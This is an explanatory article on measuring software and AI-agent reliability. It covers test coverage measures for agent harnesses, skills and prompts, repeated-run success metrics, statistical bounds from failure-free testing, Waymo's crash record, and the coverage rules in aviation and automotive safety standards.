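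The tests missed about two thirds of the planted faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test executed, and another 26% were in code that ran without any test detecting them. The tests also never reached half of the 700 decisions examined in the model-dependent code. They covered every outcome for 38% of decisions about tool requests, the highest share for any type of decision, but for only 14% of decisions that coordinate the agent's steps. Coordinating decisions may be harder to test because they can depend on everything the agent has done so far, whereas a tool request has a written format that a tester can copy and vary.

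Kimi Code's developers have built reusable test tools, including fake models that play back whole sequences of replies and local servers that imitate outside services. OpenClaw also has many fake components, but its developers assemble them separately for each test.

These tests are useful even though they leave out the model. Xiong and colleagues wrote a tool that uses a language model to generate tests for the harness, and the tool found 122 faults in recent versions of the systems. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69. In Browser Use, for example, the harness removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of the agent's actions, but it missed secrets stored in a list inside another list, a fault that a better model would not have fixed.

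The same tool did less well on 250 faults that developers had already repaired and that the tests of the time could not detect. It caught only 43, even though the researchers had told it which functions to test. The best existing alternative caught two.

### Coverage of tools, paths and models

The harness figures omit most of what a customer would call the agent's behaviour. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that testers should examine the agent's trajectory, which records its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. They find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Teams rely on their own judgement about unusual cases, samples of trajectories and acceptable failure rates.

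Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a score that combines five kinds of coverage. Suppose the parcel company's team computes it for its own agent.

| Kind | Definition | The parcel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools used / tools available | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Path | Different sequences of actions seen / estimated number possible | 12 / 18 = 0.67 |
| State | 1 − exp(−distinct states seen / λ) | 1 − exp(−50 / 50) = 0.63 |
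| Boundary | Extreme tool inputs tried / extreme inputs listed | 5 / 10 = 0.50 |
| Model | Language models tested / models the agent should work with | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

The overall score is the geometric mean:

(0.80 × 0.67 × 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.50)^(1/5) = 0.61, or 61%

Bhardwaj chose this mean because it penalises imbalance. If any of the five is zero, so is the overall score.

Nobody knows how many sequences of actions are possible, so the path score relies on an estimate that ecologists use to count species:

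```
estimated paths = paths seen + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)
```

The team has seen 12 paths, six of them once and three of them twice, so the estimated total is 12 + 36 / 6 = 18. If the next test takes a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 49 / 6, or about 21, and path coverage falls from 67% to 61%. A fall is awkward in a coverage measure, as it was for NLC in neural networks, but this one is informative. A new path this late in testing suggests that there are more to come, as a new type of trip does under the Good-Turing rule.

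Other parts of the score depend on the team's choices. The constant λ is the number of distinct states the team expects to see. If the team decides to support only the model it has tested, model coverage doubles and the overall score rises to 70% without any new tests.

Model coverage responds to a change in the learned component. If the company moves its agent to an untested model, model coverage and the overall score both drop to zero. But one run on the new model restores them, however badly that run goes. Like most coverage measures, the score also ignores how often each case comes up in use.

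Bhardwaj states that higher coverage is associated with finding more faults, and cites the experiments as confirmation. The experiments, 7,605 runs of five models in three settings, confirmed that agents differ widely in how much text they produce and how long they take. They could not confirm a link between coverage and faults, because every model passed every time in the comparison of testing methods. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation.

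### Coverage of skills

Many agents load skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, such as editing spreadsheets. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) rewrites each testable instruction in the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do that". A run covers the instruction if the condition arises. It then passes if the agent does what the instruction requires and fails if the agent doesn't.

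```
skill coverage = instructions whose condition arose / instructions in the skill
```

For example, the parcel company's skill might require the agent to call a robot back before refunding the parcel it is carrying. A test with a parcel still in the depot does not cover this instruction, but a test in which the agent refunds a parcel on a moving robot covers it, and the agent fails. Code coverage cannot distinguish the two tests, because the same lines of code issue the refund in both.

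Tan and colleagues had a language model propose the instructions and people correct them. A second model then judged the runs. On a sample, it agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time about whether an instruction was covered, and 82% when it also had to choose between pass and fail. Average coverage was between 39% and 46% for five combinations of agent and model on SkillsBench, a set of tasks for agents with skills. Most of the skills' instructions therefore never came up, so a good score on those tasks is not evidence that an agent follows them.

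They also tested whether the failed instructions help with repairs. They emphasised those instructions in the skill, ran the failed tasks three more times, and recovered 16% of the tasks on average. Some of these recoveries may be luck. If one success in three attempts counts as a recovery, an agent with a 6% chance of success per attempt would recover 17% of its failed tasks with no change to the skill.

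### Coverage of prompts

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs that a language model writes from a prompt. The method splits the prompt into requirements and uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next one, to decide which requirements the tests check. If a requirement has 10% of the weight and the target is 30%, the method triples that requirement's weights, then rescales all the weights so that they again add up to 1. This leaves the requirement with 25%.

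```
test T covers requirement R if
    surprise at T with extra attention on R − surprise at T < τ

prompt coverage = requirements covered by at least one test / all requirements
```

Surprise is the negative logarithm of a probability, and the threshold τ is zero or slightly below. In practice, the researchers ask the model whether the test follows from the prompt and use the probability of a yes answer. Suppose this probability is 0.60 normally and 0.75 with extra attention on one requirement. Surprise then falls from 0.51 to 0.29. This change of −0.22 is below a τ of −0.1, so the test covers that requirement. If extra attention on another requirement lowers the probability to 0.55, surprise rises and the test does not cover that requirement.

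In one example of prompt coverage, the prompt specifies a program that returns the average of all whole numbers from n to m, rounded and in binary, or −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program omits the −1 case. One ordinary test executes every statement in this program, so code coverage gives no reason to add another. Prompt coverage shows that no test has checked the −1 requirement, and testing it reveals the fault.

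Tambon and colleagues generated tests for two collections of programming exercises, guided by each measure in turn.

| Exercises | Faults found, guided by prompt coverage | Faults found, guided by code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 49% | 18% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57% | 24% |

The paper's "over 30%" more faults is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, prompt coverage found well over twice as many. That is a large gain, but the experiment used short programs that behave the same way on every run. A team could try the measure on an agent's instructions, since they are also a prompt, but the agent might satisfy a requirement in the test and ignore it an hour later.

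### One passed test

An agent can behave differently on the same request because a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Some variation remains even then, partly because a busy server may add numbers in a different order, which can change how they are rounded. Huo and colleagues note that the same test may therefore pass once and fail the next time, with no change to the agent.

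A single pass is weak evidence about such a system. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to pass one test as an agent that succeeds half the time. And 90% is less than it sounds if the company needs every job done. The chance of eight successes in a row, if the runs are independent, is

0.9^8 = 0.43, or 43%

Researchers use two measures of repeated success. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, they are

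```
pass@k (at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k (success in all k runs)          = p^k
```

The first suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works. The parcel company is better served by the second, because seven wrong refunds are still a problem if the eighth is correct.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add a measure of whether the agent gets the same result each time:

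```
outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks
```

The measure is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task on which it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore have different scores.

| | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
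| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The company would probably prefer the second agent, because one test of each kind of task would reveal the kind it cannot do, and a person could take over those tasks. The first agent might get any refund wrong.

Even an agent that fails every time scores 1 on outcome consistency, so this measure is not a measure of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to separate consistency from ability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (for example, to rewording of the request), and predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare but serious violation.

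The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing and handling files. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent serves an airline's customers. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

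Outcome consistency was low to modest for every model, including the newest. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. A customer should get the same result from "end my plan" as from "cancel my subscription".

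Five runs per task is a small sample, and it slightly inflates the agents' scores. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, the formula gives 0.71 on average with five runs instead of 0.64. The study also used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and a different harness could change the results. Even so, the study is much better evidence about repeated use than a table of single runs.

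### Required success rate and length of task

How capable an agent appears also depends on the success rate that a user requires. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it would succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. According to METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers run each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve of success against task length.

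In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements. The model's 50% time horizon is at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Its 80% horizon is about 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the task by a factor of at least five. At an 80% success rate, the chance that eight independent 3-hour tasks all succeed is only 17%.

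METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its log listed no later model by mid-August 2026. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 99%.

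A curve of the same general shape through the two points for Claude Mythos Preview, with length on a logarithmic scale, still gives a rough idea.

| Required success rate | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 1 hour (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 4 minutes (extrapolated) |

The last two rows are illustrations, and the true values could easily be several times higher or lower. But a company that can tolerate only one failed job in a hundred should not plan around the 16-hour figure.

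An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, these were tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By running each of its own tasks several times, a company could find out which group each one belongs in.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models perceive poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The parcel company's agent works with refunds, moving robots and impatient customers, so its success rate has to be measured on that work.

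## Estimating reliability from operation and random testing

To estimate how often software fails in use, testers have to sample that use. They draw situations at random from the operational profile, so that each kind comes up in the tests as often as it will in service. They run the software, have an oracle judge each result, and estimate the probability of failure from the number of failures and the number of runs. The method doesn't depend on how the software works inside, so it applies equally to the robot's braking rule, its network and the parcel company's agent.

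An upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning the highest value that is still plausible given the test results, is more useful than the number of failures divided by the number of tests. The National Research Council describes an early model that uses the simple division and points out that it puts reliability at 100% if there are no failures. The result is the same after ten tests as after a million.

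### Testing without a failure

Suppose the robot's operator will accept at most one failure in 10,000 encounters. A robot that fails with probability p gets through n encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is exactly at the limit, 0.0001, the robot survives 1,000 encounters about 90% of the time, so a clean record of that length proves little. The team needs an n so large that a robot at the limit would rarely survive it. For a confidence level C:

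```
(1 − p)^n = 1 − C
n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)
  = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = 29,956     for C = 95%
```

For small p, this is close to 3 / p. The 95% means that a robot worse than the limit would pass at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a robot that has passed meets the limit, which also depends on how likely the robot was to meet it before the test.

A robot that meets the operator's requirement can also fail the test. In the dry town, the robot fails about once in 50,000 encounters, one-fifth of the rate the operator allows, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a failure. The team can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows some failures.

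| Failures allowed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Chance that the dry-town robot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 55% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 76% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 87% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 98% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for no failures but extends the test to 47,400 encounters after seeing one, a robot exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

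### The limits of testing

If ten robots each meet 200 people a day, they complete the shortest of these tests in 15 days. To show that they fail at most once in 100 million encounters, they would need about 300 million encounters without a failure, which would take 410 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. This implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

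Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this improvement to one experimental program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before the model predicted the required failure rate. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, even if the model remained accurate up to that point.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes 1.3 years. A simulator can similarly present the robot with encounters back to back. But Butler and Finelli warn that somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the test.

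Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a program run for a time t0 without failing,

```
chance of running for a further time t without failure = t0 / (t0 + t)
```

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Any greater confidence must be based on something other than this operating record.

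In data from a command and control system, repairs improved reliability more slowly as testing continued. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so later repairs remove faults that cause fewer failures.

More modest claims are still possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Operation or random testing can also show whether the software meets the operator's limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters, provided that the sample is sound.

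### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With a mile as the unit of use, p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

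| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, after no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The same, after two deaths | 578 million |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion |
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, after no injuries | 3.9 million |

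It takes 8.8 billion miles to see 96 deaths, the number needed for that precision. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show by test-driving alone, before releasing a car, that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by the same reasoning, claims about injuries are practical to test. A fleet could still collect the miles after release, with the public on board.

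The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, a car would pass after 64 million miles without a death, but a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass half the time.

### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose the robot completes its 29,956 encounters without failure in the dry town, where about 300 of them fall on rainy nights. At the same confidence, those 300 encounters are compatible with a failure probability of one in 100 on such nights. In the wet town, where rainy nights make up 30% of encounters, that would mean one failure in about 330 encounters overall. The same test therefore supports a claim of one in 10,000 in the dry town but a claim 30 times weaker in the wet town.

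The formula also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If reviewers overlook half of the people the robot misses, the clean record supports only a claimed failure rate of one in 5,000. If they overlook the same people the network misses, the robot can pass a test of any length.

Independence is harder to check. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures may cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a vehicle to make a series of mistakes, and a first failure can corrupt the program's stored data and make the next one more likely. Their companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), uses a model with two numbers, the failure probability x and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure.

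```
chance of n tests without failure = (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ) × x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)
```

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. Suppose that the robot fails once in 1,000 encounters, ten times more often than the operator allows, but that its failures come in runs of ten on average because the same rain lasts all evening. Then λ is 0.9, and the robot has about a 5% chance of getting through 29,956 encounters without a failure. If its failures were independent, the chance would be about one in 10 trillion. With clustering this strong, the 95% confidence bound from a clean record is one failure in 1,000 encounters instead of one in 10,000.

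One remedy is to spread the tests out. Encounters drawn from 300 different evenings and 50 different streets provide better evidence about a year of deliveries than the same number from a single wet week. Another remedy is to treat each whole evening as the unit and count evenings with a failure, which takes far more testing time per unit.

### Updates and retraining

A record of failure-free operation applies only to the version of the software that produced it. If the robot fails on its 20,000th encounter and the developers retrain the network, the new network has no failures only because nobody has tested it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time.

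Replaying the old encounters is an easy way to catch a network that has become much worse. But it no longer gives a fair estimate of reliability if the developers trained the network on those recordings, because the network may do better on them than on people and coats it hasn't seen.

Frequent updates can keep any one version of the network from collecting enough encounters. Ten robots with 200 encounters each a day collect 14,000 a week, so if the company updates the network every week, no version reaches 29,956. Koopman (2025) raises this objection to calculations like Kalra and Paddock's in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. He writes that every update and every change in the surroundings can invalidate earlier experience.

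A new wording for the low-battery message is unlikely to affect braking, and engineers can show from the code that the two parts do not interact. They cannot make that kind of argument after retraining, which may change p for every picture. Salako and Zhao describe 2020 work by Littlewood and colleagues that lets assessors apply part of an old version's record to a new version if there is evidence that the new one is no worse. The assessor then has to say how strong that evidence is.

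### Adding evidence from before the tests

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine test results with what was known beforehand. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. In practice nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and an overly optimistic one can make an unsafe system look acceptable.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less from the assessor. The assessor makes one or two statements that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. In the basic version that Salako and Zhao describe, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit b.

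The pessimistic prior is easy to work out when there have been no failures. If the robot meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it does not, its failure probability is barely above b, because that is the unacceptable robot with the best chance of surviving the test. The confidence that the robot meets the limit is then at least

```
                 θ × (1 − ε)^n
-----------------------------------------------
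θ × (1 − ε)^n  +  (1 − θ) × (1 − b)^n
```

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters and a goal of one in 100,000:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean encounters needed to be 95% confident in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

A team that is justifiably 90% confident at the start can save more than 20,000 encounters, but justifying that confidence is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a team that relies on its methods. If all n earlier projects succeeded and the team knows nothing else, the next one will succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 80% after three projects and 92% after ten. The formula requires that the new project resemble the old ones and that the team know each of them met its goal.

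### What coverage adds to the calculation

Coverage results can enter this calculation only through θ. Salako and Zhao's examples of prior evidence include formal analysis of the code, records of similar systems and better development methods, but not coverage. A team could still use it if it had the right records. Suppose that 90% of a company's past programs that met their reliability goal had full MC/DC coverage, and that 60% of those that missed the goal had it too. For a new program with full coverage, Bayes' rule raises a θ of 50% to

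0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6, or 60%

Full coverage reduces the number of clean encounters the team needs from about 32,700 to 28,200, a 14% reduction in testing. That reduction depends on the 90% and 60% figures, which few companies have measured.

Code coverage does not change θ for the robot's network. It reaches 100% whether the network's parameters are good or bad, so both percentages in the calculation are 100.

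Sundell, Lundqvist and Forsberg, in *Safety-Critical Software* (2020), give coverage a more direct role. They tested a military aircraft's electronic warfare software with random inputs and estimated how likely a random input is to trigger a fault that the tests had not found:

```
u = (different faults found)² / (failures × tests)
estimate = s × u × exp(−u) + (1 − s) × failures / tests
```

Here s is the share of possible inputs that the tests could reach, and Sundell and colleagues use code coverage in its place. In an invented example with 10,000 tests, 100 failures and 20 different faults, u is 0.0004. The estimate is 0.0004 with 100% coverage and 0.0031 with 72%. Nearly all of the second figure comes from the untested part, which the method assumes is as faulty as the tested part was when testing began.

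The estimates were encouragingly consistent across 85 test suites on one version of the software, but there was no full list of faults to compare them with. The method assumes that the program contains more than 50 faults and that the tests sample inputs uniformly. Its result is therefore a failure probability per random input, which equals the failure probability in use only if the inputs in use are also random. For the robot's network, s would always be 100%, so the term for untested inputs would be zero.

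### When a clean record lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao also let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent, which can have strange effects. Suppose an assessor assigns a 90% chance that the robot's probability of failure per encounter is one in 100,000, and a 9% chance that it is one in 1,000, with independent failures in both cases. The remaining 1% covers the case where the probability is also one in 1,000 but the tests all come out the same way, perhaps because they all take place in the same weather.

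| Encounters without a failure | Confidence that the robot meets the limit of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 30,000 | 98.5% |
| 300,000 | 82% |

As the robot completes more encounters without failure, confidence in its reliability rises and then falls. Even a good robot should have failed about three times in 300,000 encounters, so a perfect record begins to suggest that the tests cannot reveal a failure. One isolated failure would rule out the possibility that every test gives the same result. This is why, in some of the cases Salako and Zhao analyse, a record with a few failures gives more confidence than one with none.

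They advise assessors to check before testing whether they have enough prior confidence for good results to help. If they don't, the test is futile because a long run without failures will eventually lower their confidence. In ordinary cases, each failure still requires much more testing.

### Weighting cells by their use

A team that moves its robot to another town can reuse old results if it sorts them by situation. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide a vehicle's inputs into classes and estimate the failure probability as

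```
sum over all classes of (share of use) × 1 / (2 + tests in that class)
```

provided that none of the tests failed. Suppose the robot has passed 9,900 tests by day and 100 on rainy nights. For the dry town, the estimate is

0.99 / 9,902 + 0.01 / 102 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000

For the wet town it is

0.70 / 9,902 + 0.30 / 102 = 0.003, or one in 330

The estimate also shows the team where to test next. Another 10,000 clean tests on rainy nights would bring the wet-town figure down to one in 10,000. (This robot would in fact fail about ten of them. With failures, 1 is replaced by the number of failures plus 1, and the estimate becomes roughly one in 2,500.)

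Haensel and colleagues propose that a fleet keep reporting what it encounters, so that the manufacturer can update the shares and order more tests when the estimated risk rises. They tried this with data from two real cities. The process has to start again for each new version of the software.

The formula gives very pessimistic estimates when there are many classes. It gives an untested class a 50% chance of failure. If the team runs 10,000 tests without a failure, spread evenly over 1,000 classes, each class has ten tests and an estimated failure rate of 1/12, or about 8%. If the same tests are all in a single class, the estimate is 1/10,002, or about 0.01%. The true failure rate is the same in both cases, so the team should divide its tests into classes only where it expects the robot to behave differently.

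Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to the learned component in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. One labelled input can then supply the correct label for its whole cell. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs in service will fall into it and what share of its inputs the network gets wrong. They multiply these two estimates for each cell and add up the results to estimate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input.

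Suppose that cells with dark-coated people at night make up 0.1% of the robot's pictures and the network gets 20% of them wrong, while it gets 0.001% of all other pictures wrong. The total is

0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.00001 = 0.00021

and the rare cells account for 95% of it. Research on small alterations to pictures usually looks for as many errors as possible. Dong and colleagues need the proportion of errors instead, and they weight it by use, which is why their result is a reliability figure. They demonstrated the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

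This method is hard to apply to pictures. The possible pictures from a million-pixel camera fill far more cells than any team can sample, and the cells without data still need estimates. The method also gives a probability of error per picture, whereas the robot takes ten pictures a second and fails only if it misses the person for long enough to brake too late. Because consecutive pictures look much alike, their errors are not independent, so multiplying the per-picture probabilities does not give the probability that the robot fails.

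### Waymo's driving record

The largest public record for autonomous software comes from Waymo, which publishes the distance its vehicles have driven without a human driver. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271 million miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

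Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, 357 fewer in which an airbag deployed and 55 fewer with a serious injury or death. These differences and the percentages imply the approximate counts below. The intervals use the same kind of arithmetic and treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
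|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These results are strong for the five cities combined. Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents* also gives Waymo's figures of 93% fewer collisions with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

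The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024 covering about 50 million miles. Companies must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers first judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles met this standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure.

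Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied widely between cities, so the average may not hold in a city that is considering a robotaxi service. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, although IIHS cautioned that the sample there was small.

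Single cities have too little data on serious crashes. *Data*, an Arizona news report, gives Phoenix rates through December 2025 of 0.01 serious crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.10 for human drivers. Over 68.6 million miles, those rates amount to about one crash for Waymo and seven for human drivers, and the true reduction could be between about 20% and over 99%. In Atlanta, ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 37% chance of recording none.

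Deaths are rarer still, and federal data for June 2025 to May 2026 list only one, a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell and was hit by another car. This death counts because the human rate includes such deaths too. Even if it was the only death on record, the 95% upper bound is 4.74 / 271 million miles, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 for human drivers. Bringing the bound down to that figure would take 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in spring 2027 at the 4 million miles a week that ArenaEV reports, if nobody else died. The human figure is a rough benchmark because it covers all American roads and dates from 2013.

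Road type also affects the other comparisons. TechSpot notes that the institute's data come from low-speed streets and include no highways, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its vehicles handle construction sites. The benchmark is also an average that includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Koopman warns that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances, which gives companies an incentive to compare themselves with a flattering rate.

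All these figures pool many releases of the software. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and has serious crashes at the human rate would have fewer than one a week. A new release would therefore need about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it has fewer of them than human drivers. Injury crashes give an earlier warning because they are more frequent. Human drivers would have about 15 in 4 million miles, and Waymo's vehicles have had about three. The release that drove past stopped school buses in autumn 2025 would have passed either check, since Waymo reported no collisions from that fault.

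## How standards and regulators use these measures

Standards for safety-critical software require code coverage as a check on the tests, in stricter forms for more dangerous functions. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that the tests never executed. The standards do not convert coverage into a failure rate.

### Aircraft software

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and aviation authorities normally use it to judge the software on board aircraft. Engineers first work out the worst effect a failure could have, and that effect determines the software's level.

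| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required | Limit for the whole system, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision and MC/DC | One in a billion |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Statement and decision | One in 10 million |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Statement | One in 100,000 |
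| D | Minor | None | One in 1,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Decision coverage is nearly the same as branch coverage. At levels A to C, the tests must also exercise the data and calls that pass between components.

The last column comes from separate guidance for large aeroplanes and applies to a whole system, including its hardware. DO-178C explicitly rules out reading the top row to mean that software with full MC/DC coverage fails less than once in a billion hours. A software level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not enter a failure rate for software in their safety calculations as they would for hardware. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could test software for long enough to measure such a rate.

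Suppose the robot's braking rule were level A aircraft software. Its developers would start with a requirement for the whole system, such as that the robot must stop before reaching a person. From this they would derive the detailed requirement to brake if p is above 0.5 and d is under 4. They would have to trace every line of code to a requirement and test that the code meets each requirement. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also examine abnormal conditions, such as failed equipment and invalid inputs.

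The developers measure coverage only after that. They have to explain any line the tests missed, and can't simply write a test that runs it.

NASA suggests a similar scale for its own software. Class A, the most critical, should have 100% statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. Class B should have 100% statement and decision coverage, and the project and the responsible engineering authority agree on an MC/DC figure. For classes C and D, they agree on all three figures.

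### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has levels that run the other way. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) go from A, the least demanding, to D. The 2018 edition recommends these measures of coverage:

| Share executed | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branches | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
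| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
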